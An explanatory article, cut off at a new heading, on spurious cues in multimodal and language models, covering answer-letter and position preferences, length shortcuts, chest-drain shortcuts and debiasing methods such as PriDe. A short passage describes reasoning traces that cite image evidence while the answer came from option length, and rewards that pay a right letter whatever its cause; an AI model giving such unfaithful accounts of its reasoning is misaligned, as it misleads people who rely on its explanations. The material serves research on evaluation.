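# Spurious cues in multimodal reasoning models: answer-letter preferences, wording shortcuts and what they do to trust in the output

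## What counts as a spurious cue

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, video or audio as input. Researchers often test such models with multiple-choice questions because a program can score a reply by comparing one letter with an answer key. But a model can choose the right letter without solving the problem by relying on a spurious cue, which is a feature of the input that predicts the answer in some data but is not what makes the answer correct.

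Take an invented question about a chest X-ray, "What does this film show?", with four options:

- A. Pneumonia
- B. A pneumothorax, with a visible line where the edge of the partly collapsed lung has come away from the chest wall
- C. An enlarged heart
- D. A rib fracture

Suppose a multiple-choice question shows a chest image, and the correct answer, B, is a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. A model can get the mark by finding the line at the lung's edge in the image. It can get the same mark by picking the longest option, since question writers often spend more words on the correct one, or by leaning towards the letter B whenever it is unsure.

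Picking the longest option is a shortcut, which means answering from spurious cues instead of using the ability the test is meant to measure. It is a lexical shortcut because it depends on wording. Other lexical shortcuts rely on absolute terms such as "always" or on words that the question shares with one option. The lean towards B is an option prior, a preference among the options that a model has before it takes the question and image into account. A preference for the label "B", wherever it appears in the list, is a letter preference, which many papers call token bias. A preference for the second option, whatever its label, is a position preference. The X-ray question can't show which of these two preferences the model has, because B is also the second option.

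Chance level, the score that random guessing earns, is 25% with four options, and a shortcut can score well above it. Suppose the longest option is correct in 45% of the questions on a test about X-rays. A model that reads the image correctly in 40% of cases and guesses at random in the rest scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55%. If it picks the longest option in the rest instead, and the cue works equally well there, it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45, or 67%, a gain of twelve points without reading any more X-rays correctly.

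A test of this kind should reward visual grounding, the dependence of an answer on what the image shows. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether the answer flips when the experimenter swaps in an image with the opposite diagnosis, and whether it stays the same when the image changes in ways that don't affect the diagnosis. Two of its four models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, gave no positive answers on 432 films that showed a pneumothorax. On one of these films, Qwen's explanation for its "No" described lungs that appeared fully inflated.

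A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that an answer is grounded in the image. This matters most for reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before answering. A trace can describe the edge of a collapsed lung even if the model chose option B because of its length.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to lower its error on the training data. Using any feature that predicts the answer in that data lowers the error, and the usual error measure doesn't account for whether the feature is relevant. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The moons were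 also smaller, so shape, location and the number of white pixels each predicted the answer, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended feature. The network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the layout changed.

More data of the same kind does not help much, because if cows mostly stand on grass, a larger collection of photographs will mostly add more cows on grass. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the rule a network learns depends on how easy each possible rule is to learn, which varies with the architecture, the data, the error measure and the training procedure.

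Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to release the air trapped around the lung in pneumothorax, are a medical example with firmer numbers. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, assembled training X-rays in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. In such data, a drain alone triples the odds of pneumothorax, and its absence cuts them to a third. They measured the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was 0.995 on test X-rays where only the diseased patients had drains, and 0.23 where only the healthy patients had them. At 0.23, the classifier scored the healthy patient higher in roughly three pairs out of four.

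Kina and Petersen then rescaled the scores separately for films with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups, and both figures were 0.73. So the network had detected signs of the disease, but its final layer gave more weight to the drain. The test set had only 100 images, and an automatic classifier supplied the drain labels, but noise is unlikely to explain an error that large.

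Studies that only compare films with and without drains are harder to interpret. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in a model trained on medical images and text. They also inspected five films by eye and found that three labelled "no drain" contained one. Such mislabelling mixes the two groups and can hide a gap. Even a real gap may reflect other differences between treated and untreated patients.

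Large multimodal models can also rely on spurious cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that when one model was prompted to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the concepts that most influenced its answers. This included pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already suspected illness.

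### When the chest tube is the finding

A chest tube can be a spurious cue or a legitimate one, depending on the question. It is spurious when the question is whether the patient has a pneumothorax, because the tube is there as a treatment and so reveals the answer, but legitimate when the question is which device the film shows. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a system that reports both pneumothorax and chest tubes, and used it to search a large set of films for missed cases of pneumothorax. Relying on the tube would be little help in that search, because a patient whose pneumothorax nobody noticed is unlikely to have had a tube put in for it.

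*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation. A model should ignore the punctuation, but it needs the word "not" to understand a sentence, even though that word alone never determines what the sentence implies.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition that handles such cases. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined how papers justify the word "spurious". In its sample, 44% cited failure on new data, 36% irrelevance to the task, 28% harm and 18% a departure from how humans would do the task, with some overlap. If chest tubes accompany treated pneumothorax in every hospital, the correlation holds on new data, so a definition based only on generalisation would not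 count the tube as a spurious cue. A definition based on relevance would, but someone must then decide for each question what makes the answer correct, because correlations computed over a whole dataset cannot establish this.

### Earlier evidence from exams and datasets

People who write exams for humans met the problem first. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. The web page *Haladyna (2002)* reproduces the list, and several entries guard against the student who does not know the material but can read the options:

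- keep the options about equal in length;
- vary the place of the right answer;
- avoid giveaway words such as "always", "never" and "absolutely";
- avoid "clang associations", meaning options that echo words in the question;
- make every wrong option plausible.

These rules rest mostly on professional consensus. *Distractor functioning in modified items* (2014) notes that researchers had empirically tested only a handful of them, including the one on option length. The list is still a good source of possible cues to check for, and a later audit of medical models uses it that way.

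An early warning about spurious cues in machine learning came from visual question answering, the task of answering a plain-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the task and a large dataset for it. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined how well that dataset's questions could be answered without the image. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, partly because the question writers could see the image and tended to ask about things in it. A model that received only the question reached 48.21% accuracy, compared with 60.36% for the best model that also received the image.

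To remedy this, they looked for a second, similar image with a different answer for each question. Without retraining, the best model dropped to 54.22% on the new set. Training on the full balanced set raised it to 59.14%, while a question-only model with the same training reached 43.01%. The advantage of having the image grew from about 12 points to about 16. One reason the question-only score stayed as high as it did is that annotators could find no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, since, for example, very few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow.

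Text-only datasets had a similar flaw. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypothesis alone. It was right 67.0% of the time on the SNLI dataset, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use "nobody" and "never" in contradictions, general words such as "animal" in implied hypotheses, and longer sentences when the premise left the hypothesis open.

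In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, they did better than always guessing the most common label. They acknowledged that some of this success might come from ordinary background knowledge, which is a fair basis for judging a sentence, rather than from statistical accident.

Full models relied on more than these habits. Gururangan and colleagues also tested three strong models on the items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the whole SNLI test to 72.7% on those items, which is a large drop, but it still answered most of them correctly.

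McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a sharper test of whether models assume that a premise implies a hypothesis whenever it contains all the hypothesis's words. This rule works for many pairs, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". In the common MNLI training set, they counted 2,158 examples that fit the rule and 261 that broke it, so a model had little to gain from learning a better one. Four models, including the then state-of-the-art BERT, were almost always right on test pairs where the rule gave the correct label. Where it gave the wrong label, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, with chance at 50%. Adding examples like those in the test to the training data reduced the failures, which suggests that the original data caused much of the problem. The methods remain more useful than the scores, which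 come from old models and are not evidence about current ones.

### What each kind of test can answer

In the X-ray question, an experimenter who suspects a habit of choosing B can shuffle the options so that the pneumothorax moves to D. If the model keeps answering B across many such questions, it has a letter or position preference. If its answer moves to D with the pneumothorax, that habit isn't determining the answer, but the model may still be choosing it because it is the longest option.

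In a partial-input test, the experimenter withholds the image or the question and measures how accurate the model still is. This can show that the remaining input was enough to answer from, but not whether the model relies on that input when nothing is withheld. In a matched edit, which tests reliance more directly, the experimenter removes one suspected cue and leaves the correct answer and the rest of the item unchanged. Here that would mean shortening option B to "A pneumothorax". If accuracy drops over many items edited this way, the model was relying on length.

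Faithfulness, the degree to which a reasoning trace reports what determined the answer, is a separate question. To test it, researchers plant a hint, such as a note claiming that the answer is C, and check whether a model that switches to C mentions the note in its trace.

Researchers take measurements inside the model to find the layers and components where a preference for B arises, which replies alone cannot reveal. They use training experiments to study what causes or strengthens the preference. Many of these experiments concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward whenever an automatic check finds its final answer correct. On the X-ray question, the check compares one letter with the answer key, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model chose it for being the longest option or because of the edge of the lung in the image.

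## Preferences for answer letters and positions

In a permutation test, the experimenter changes only the order of the options across a set of questions and counts how often the model chooses an option with different content. If the model answered from content alone, the count would be zero.

*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measures how consistently a model chooses the same option when the options are reordered. A question with four options has 24 possible orders. The measure is the share of those orders in which the model gives its most frequent choice, averaged over all questions. It is 100% for a model that never changes its choice and 25% for one that always answers B, because each option stands at B in 6 of the 24 orders. Xue, Hu and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaMA2, a language model from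 Meta, to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the smaller model scored 78.9% and the larger one 80.5%, so on average each departed from its most frequent choice in about a fifth of the orders.

A score of 100% would not rule out that the model tends to pick the longest option, because reordering the options doesn't change their lengths. If the model samples its answers from its probabilities, the test also needs a baseline, because some answers will change even when the order stays the same.

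### Moving the correct answer

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of these preferences in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 text-only language models on MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. In one experiment they moved the correct answer to the same letter in every question. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on MMLU, in per cent.

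| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B trails GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points when the answers are in their original order, but leads by 3 when every correct answer is moved to A. Falcon-Instruct-40B's score rises or falls by more than 13 points depending on where the correct answers are placed. These models are long out of date, so the figures can't be applied to current ones, but the test works on any model.

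Zheng and colleagues measure a model's preference for answer letters by comparing its recall for each letter. Recall for A, for example, is the share of questions whose correct answer is A that the model gets right. They use recall because counting how often a model picks each letter is misleading if the answer key itself favours a letter. The standard deviation of these recalls, here called the recall spread, is zero when the model does equally well at every letter. On MMLU it was 8.5 points for LLaMA-30B and 5.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

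Models of the same family, trained on the same data, preferred different letters, so the training data alone is unlikely to explain the preferences, even if some letter is correct more often in it. Zheng and colleagues suspect an interaction between the data, the size of the model and the training settings, but this is more a guess than a finding. Within one model, the preference was fairly similar across subjects, but it could change with the prompt. LLaMA-30B tended to avoid C when it was given only the question, and to favour C when the prompt also contained five solved examples.

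### Separating the letter from its place

Reversing the labels shows whether a model that favours A prefers the letter or the first position. If the options are labelled D, C, B, A from top to bottom, a model that prefers the letter A will favour the last option, while a model that prefers the first position will favour D.

Reversal keeps B and C in the two middle positions, so it cannot distinguish a model that favours both letters equally from one that favours those positions. Random relabelling, such as B, D, A, C, avoids this problem because any letter can appear in any position.

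Zheng and colleagues relabelled the options at random and, in a separate test, removed the labels and had the model give the text of its chosen option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall spread on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 5.1 with random labels and to 1.0 with none. If the model had favoured certain positions in the list, random labels should have evened out its recalls, and removing the labels should have made little difference. They concluded that letter preference is the main cause of the uneven recall.

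That conclusion fits GPT-3.5 Turbo better than some of the other models. Without labels, LLaMA-30B's spread fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and LLaMA2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because its letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other. Removing the labels also changes the task for the open models, because the experimenters had to compare the length-adjusted probabilities of four whole phrases instead of the probabilities of four letters. Average accuracy fell by 2.9 points on ARC and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, so removing labels helps diagnose the bias but is a poor way to correct it.

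Changing the prompt did not help much either. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias raised its spread on MMLU slightly, to 6.1. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the spread to 4.5, though this does not show what much longer reasoning would do. The spread was 3.8 with the numerals 1 to 4 as labels and 6.8 with lower-case letters.

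### How PriDe removes the preference

The direct way to cancel a preference is to ask every question with its options in several orders and average the probabilities that each option receives. With four options, using every order takes 24 runs per question, while rotating the list so that each option appears once at each letter takes 4. Zheng and colleagues designed a method that needs fewer runs, PriDe (short for debiasing with prior estimation), which measures the preference on a few questions and removes it from the rest.

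PriDe starts from an assumption about the probability that a model gives to each letter. This observed probability is the product of two parts, a prior for the letter and a probability based on the content of the option at that letter:

observed(letter) = prior(letter) × content(option at that letter) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the observed probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

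log observed(letter) = log prior(letter) + log content(option at that letter) − log Z

The next step is to average this equation over the four rotations. Across them, each of the four options stands at A once, so the content term for A averages over all four options. The content term for B averages over the same four options and comes out the same, as do those for C and D. Z can differ from one rotation to the next, but within a rotation it is the same for every letter, so it cannot favour any of them. Only the prior still differs between letters:

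average of log observed(letter) = log prior(letter) + a constant

Undoing the logarithm and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the prior. This doesn't require the correct answers. To correct the observed probabilities for a new question, PriDe divides each one by the prior for its letter and rescales again.

For example, a model choosing between pneumonia (A) and pneumothorax (B) might give A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45. When the two options are swapped, it might give A 0.65 and B 0.35. It answers A both times, so its diagnosis changes from pneumonia to pneumothorax. Averaging the logarithms of A's two probabilities and exponentiating the result gives √(0.55 × 0.65), about 0.60. The same steps for B give √(0.45 × 0.35), about 0.40. These add up to roughly 1 without rescaling, so the prior is about 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

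Dividing the first pair of probabilities by the prior gives 0.55 ÷ 0.6 = 0.917 for A and 0.45 ÷ 0.4 = 1.125 for B. These become about 0.45 and 0.55 when rescaled to sum to 1, so the answer changes from pneumonia to pneumothorax. The same correction also gives pneumothorax for the swapped version.

This saves no computation on a single question, because finding the prior requires running both orders. The saving comes from averaging the priors from a small sample of questions and applying that average to the rest, which then need only one run each. With a 5% sample, a four-option test takes 1.15 times as much computation as an ordinary run, compared with 4 times for rotating the options in every question. On ARC, PriDe with a 5% sample cut the recall spread by an average of 5.6 points across the 20 models and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Rotating every question cut the spread by 8.6 points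 and raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Some of that larger gain probably comes from averaging four attempts at the same question, which also reduces errors unrelated to letters.

Correcting with an approximate prior can also make a small bias larger. PriDe raised LLaMA2-70B's spread on ARC from 2.3 points to 5.2.

### What the correction assumes

PriDe assumes that the letter prior and the judgement of content act independently, that the order of the options does not affect the judgement of content, and that one average prior suits most questions. The last assumption is the weakest, since just five solved examples changed the letter that LLaMA-30B favoured. Zheng and colleagues advise estimating the prior again when the subject matter changes.

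The method also doesn't separate letter preferences from position preferences. In its rotations A always stays at the top, so the prior for A includes any preference for the first position. This is harmless for someone who only wants a fairer score, but it means that PriDe can't show which of the two preferences a model has. The correction also doesn't remove biases tied to an option's content. A preference for long options, for example, ends up in the content-based probability as if it were knowledge.

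PriDe is also harder to apply to reasoning models. It uses the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the model is about to give its answer. After several pages of reasoning, the text has usually named an option already, and the probability of that letter is close to 1. Any preference may have affected the model earlier, while it was deciding which option to argue for. To measure that preference, an experimenter would have to generate many complete traces for each order of the options and count the final answers.

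The same goes for commercial models whose providers hide the probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was one such model, Zheng and colleagues approximated the probabilities by drawing 100 answers per prompt. That takes little compute when the answer is a single letter, but if the model writes a long trace each time, one four-option question in the estimation sample would require 400 traces. A letter that never appears in 100 draws is also a problem, because its estimated probability is zero, which has no logarithm.

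*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) measures a model's position preferences without using probabilities. It repeatedly sends the model a prompt with no meaningful content and counts which positions the model picks. It then places the correct answers of a real test mostly in positions the model seldom picks. In a preliminary experiment, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, scored 0.533 on MMLU, down from 0.670, when all correct answers were in the positions it favoured least.

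The drop shows how much placement matters, but 0.533 understates the model's ability because every correct answer was put where the model tends not to choose it, just as putting them all in the position it chooses most often would overstate its ability. The model's preference on empty prompts may also differ from its preference on real questions.

Another result from Jeong and colleagues is suspect. Hiding the labels left Haiku's accuracy at 0.671 and shuffling the options left it at 0.646, but doing both lowered it to 0.238, slightly below chance. Because each change did little harm on its own, this drop looks more like a fault in matching unlabelled replies to options. Jeong and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the model could no longer use shortcuts.

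### Vision-language models

All of this evidence comes from text. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, ran the label reversal on models that also take images. They built 63,894 questions from photo collections of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars, food and wild species. Each question asks which of four descriptions matches a photograph. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters.

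The questions have three levels of difficulty, depending on how closely the wrong descriptions resemble the right one. For a yellow-headed blackbird, the wrong descriptions are of things such as vehicles or food in an easy question, other birds in a medium one, and the most similar birds in a hard one. Only half of the questions include the name of the species or model in the description.

On the easy bird questions without names, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an open model from 2023, chose the four letters about equally often. On the hard ones, it chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct. It still did this when A labelled the last option, so the preference was for the letter rather than the position. With numerals as labels, it favoured "1", whether that labelled the first option or the last. InternVL2.5-8B leaned less strongly towards A on hard questions and hardly at all on the others.

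Under the PriDe equation, a constant preference would be obvious on hard questions and nearly invisible on easy ones. This is a simpler explanation than difficulty creating the preference. With the earlier prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the model still gives B a probability of 0.93 if the content favours B by 0.95 to 0.05. The prior decides the answer only when the content favours B by less than 1.5 to 1. Zheng and colleagues found a matching pattern in text, where PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. The counts for LLaVA do not show whether its prior grew or stayed the same and affected more answers.

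The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, is harder to classify. On hard questions with reversed labels, it often chose D, which was then at the top. With labels in the normal order, it favoured C according to the paper's text but A according to the figure caption, so it remains unclear whether the model has a position preference.

Reversing the labels also caused this model to make errors that no preference explains well. On easy dog questions without names, its accuracy fell from 100% to 70.33%, even though the wrong options had nothing to do with dogs. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 100%. Some of the effect of reversing labels in a weak model may therefore come from difficulty with an unfamiliar list, and experimenters should check the results on easy questions before concluding that those on hard questions show a preference.

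Like PriDe, the method of Atabuzzaman and colleagues corrects for letter preference, but it estimates the preference differently. They average the model's letter probabilities over prompts without content, do the same over a random tenth of the real questions, and combine the two averages into one correction for each letter. They then subtract the correction from the model's raw scores, giving it more weight when the model is less confident. They subtract half the correction when the top option's raw score is 2 above the average score, and about a twentieth when it is 5 above. The method can therefore change the model's answer only when the options' scores are fairly close.

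LLaVA's accuracy rose by 0 to 21.33 points, depending on the question set. The largest gain was on medium dog questions with names, from 45.00% to 66.33%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had far less to correct, and its accuracy changed by −0.70 to +1.84 points.

The correction never raised LLaVA's accuracy on hard questions by more than 6.53 points, even though the model's letter preference was strongest there. On the hard bird questions without names, where it had overused A, accuracy rose only from 37.50% to 38.60%. The model probably couldn't distinguish the descriptions well enough to answer much better even without its preference for A. The results include only accuracy, not how often the model chose each letter after the correction, so they are indirect evidence that the preference shrank.

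### Training the link between letter and content

Xue and colleagues argue instead that a model may recognise the correct content but fail to connect it with the letter beside it, and so default to a preferred letter. They therefore change the training rather than correct the output.

Ordinary training on multiple-choice questions rewards only the letter. Their method trains the model to produce the letter together with the option's text, and gives extra weight to the letter. It also lowers the probability of false pairings, such as "B. A rib fracture" for the X-ray question.

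They measure the preference by moving all correct answers to each letter in turn and averaging the size of the change in accuracy. For the smaller LLaMA2 model on MMLU, the changes after letter-only training were 11.1, 9.0, 3.8 and 6.8 points, an average of 7.7. The first two steps of the full method reduced this average to 3.0, and it fell to 2.7 after the false pairings were added. For the larger model, the full method reduced the average from 3.8 to 3.0, but training on letter and text without the extra weight raised it to 5.6.

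Consistency improved much less. The smaller model's average change fell by almost two thirds, but its agreement with itself across all 24 orders rose only from 78.9% to 80.8%. The larger model's rose from 80.5% to 81.0%. So most of the inconsistency remained after the models had largely lost their overall preference for particular letters. A model can favour B in one question and D in the next, and these errors cancel out when averaged for each letter. PriDe has the same limitation when it applies one average prior to every question.

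The choice between the two remedies depends on what the user has access to. PriDe needs the model's probabilities, but not correct answers or retraining. The training method needs solved questions and the ability to retrain the model. Xue and colleagues tested it only on text.

### Skewed answer keys

A model can have a letter preference, and a test can have a skewed answer key, in which some letter or position is correct more often than the others. Either can exist without the other, and the model's score depends on how they combine.

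A model that knows the answer to 40% of the questions on a four-option test and answers C to the rest will score 55% if each letter is correct equally often. It would get the same score by guessing at random on the questions it does not know, so the overall score does not reveal the preference. If C is correct in 40% of the questions, and equally often among those the model does not know, the score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40, or 64%. A second model with the same knowledge and a habit of answering A would score below 55% on that test, because the other letters are correct less often, and would rank lower only because of the answer key.

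Balancing the answer key removes this unfair advantage but not the preference itself. The preference can still lower accuracy by overriding weak but correct judgements, as it did with the pneumothorax above. When Zheng and colleagues randomly shuffled the options, the recall spreads showed no consistent change.

In an extreme case, the multiple-choice version of a 2026 experiment on three-dimensional reasoning always put the correct answer third. Models saw two views of an object made of 10 to 15 blocks and had to give its volume. Across twelve open models, accuracy was an average of 39 points higher when they chose from five options than when they had to give a number. Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 100% with the images removed by choosing the third option every time. It may not prefer the third option in general, since it may have chosen the middle of the list because it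 had no other information. If the correct option had been placed at random, always choosing the third would have scored about 20%.

A skewed answer key can also distort a correction. The method of Atabuzzaman and colleagues averages the model's answers over real questions, so if C is correct more often, a model that answers well will look biased towards C and lose points for it. Their key was nearly even, which avoids the problem. PriDe avoids it by rotating every option through every letter.

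How often each letter is correct in the training questions may also matter. Xue and colleagues note that the letters are about equally common among the correct answers in CommonsenseQA's training questions but not in MMLU's. After letter-only training, the smaller LLaMA2 model had an average change of 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 7.7 on MMLU, and the larger one had changes of 2.8 and 3.8. They suspect that the training questions explain the difference, but the two benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

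### Questions written by models

Skewed answer keys are likely to become more common as developers use models to write test questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option questions about school subjects and news articles, and five vision-language models write questions about images. Nothing in the tasks favoured any position for the correct answer.

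Every model produced an uneven answer key, and models from the same family tended to favor the same letters. Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all models used D too rarely.

To measure the skew, Tang and colleagues add up how far each letter's share lies from 25%. Half of that sum is the proportion of questions whose correct answer would have to move to another letter to make the answer key even. For the image questions, it was about 41% for both LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, 27% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24% for Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers.

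When the ten language models wrote questions on school subjects, leaving out the answer letters raised the odds that the correct option came first by 76%. DeepSeek-Reasoner put it first in 28.5% of questions with letters and 55.2% without. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and favoured the third position. The letters therefore seem to suppress a preference for the first position when models write questions. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions, however, the letters were the main source of the imbalance. A model's habits in writing questions are not a reliable guide to its habits in answering them.

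Telling the models to spread the correct answers evenly across the letters helped. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro then came close to an even spread on the news and image questions they wrote, but smaller models still had difficulty. A more dependable fix is to have a program shuffle the options after the model writes them, which evens out the spread regardless of the model's bias. Options such as "both A and B" need rewording first, because shuffling changes what they refer to.

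## Whether longer reasoning weakens position preference

Researchers often expect a model that reasons before it answers to depend less on an option's position. Option priors matter most when a model is nearly undecided, and reasoning through the problem should make that happen less often. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) traces this expectation to an analogy with human psychology, in which fast, intuitive judgement produces biases that deliberation can override. If the analogy holds, bias should decrease as models reason more.

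Studies disagree on whether longer reasoning weakens position preference, partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare a model that reasons with one that doesn't, while others compare questions where a single model reasons at length with questions where it reasons briefly. Most studies keep the answer labels in alphabetical order, so an apparent preference for the first position may be a preference for the letter A.

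### Turning reasoning on

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each letter in turn on about 14,000 MMLU questions. They measured the gap between a model's accuracy when the correct answer was at its best letter and when it was at its worst. They ran eight models with thinking mode off, first asking for the answer alone and then adding "Let's think step by step". They repeated both tests with five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

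| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Answer only, five examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

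Without examples, written reasoning cut the average gap from 8.0 points to 3.5. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V3.2, whose small gap doubled, and GPT-5.2, whose gap didn't change without examples and grew by almost 6 points with them.

The benefit was also less dependable outside English. With the step-by-step prompt, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and the gap for GPT-5.2 was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Li and colleagues interpret these gaps as position bias. However, they scored replies by matching the option label, so replies in an unexpected format could account for part of such large gaps in strong models.

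Li and colleagues then turned on the thinking mode of the two DeepSeek models, which makes them write a much longer trace. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less from letter to letter. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even across letters, so there was little variation to reduce, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. They call thinking models "nearly immune to position bias", which is a strong conclusion to draw from two models by one company.

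### Shuffled options on the LSAT

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is the entrance exam for American law schools, with five options per question. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past tests, once in the original order and once in a shuffled order that was the same for every model. The table shows how many questions each of four models got right in only one of the two orders.

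| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, shuffled (%) | Right only in original order | Right only in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 3 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 150 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 63.1 | 130 | 129 |

The last two are small models trained to imitate the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On 25% to 30% of the questions, shuffling changed whether they were right, compared with 0.5% to 6.2% for the six stronger models. No model's accuracy changed significantly on these questions or on a 77-question test that postdates the models' training data.

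Ku concludes that the small models' answers varied by chance rather than position, because they lost about as many questions as they gained. But a position preference would produce the same balance. A model that favours C will tend to lose questions when the shuffle moves the correct answer away from C, and gain questions when the shuffle moves the correct answer to C. If correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, these losses and gains will be about equal.

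Two other results from Ku support the conclusion better. The models' choices did not differ significantly from an even split across the five letters, which counts against a strong general preference in the small models. The small models also often changed their answers without any shuffling. When Ku asked each question five times with the options in the same order, they gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of the questions. Chance variation could therefore explain much of the change in answers after shuffling, though preferences that differ from question to question could also contribute.

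GPT-5's letter counts provide little evidence about its position preference, because a model that is right 99% of the time will closely match the answer key whichever letter it prefers. The five changed results are better evidence. They show that any such preference made almost no difference to GPT-5's score on this exam, but there were few chances for one to appear.

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, argues that any single shuffle mixes position bias with random variation in the answers and differences in content. Tamba proposes a tool that runs each question with its answer options in every possible order.

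Ku also didn't test the effect of reordering with reasoning switched off. Ku did disable thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in a separate experiment on accuracy, which fell on the 1,037 questions from 98.8% to 95.5% and from 97.9% to 95.4%, respectively. The LSAT results therefore show that strong reasoning models, all since superseded, can be almost unaffected by option order, but they don't establish that reasoning is the cause.

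### The position of a document

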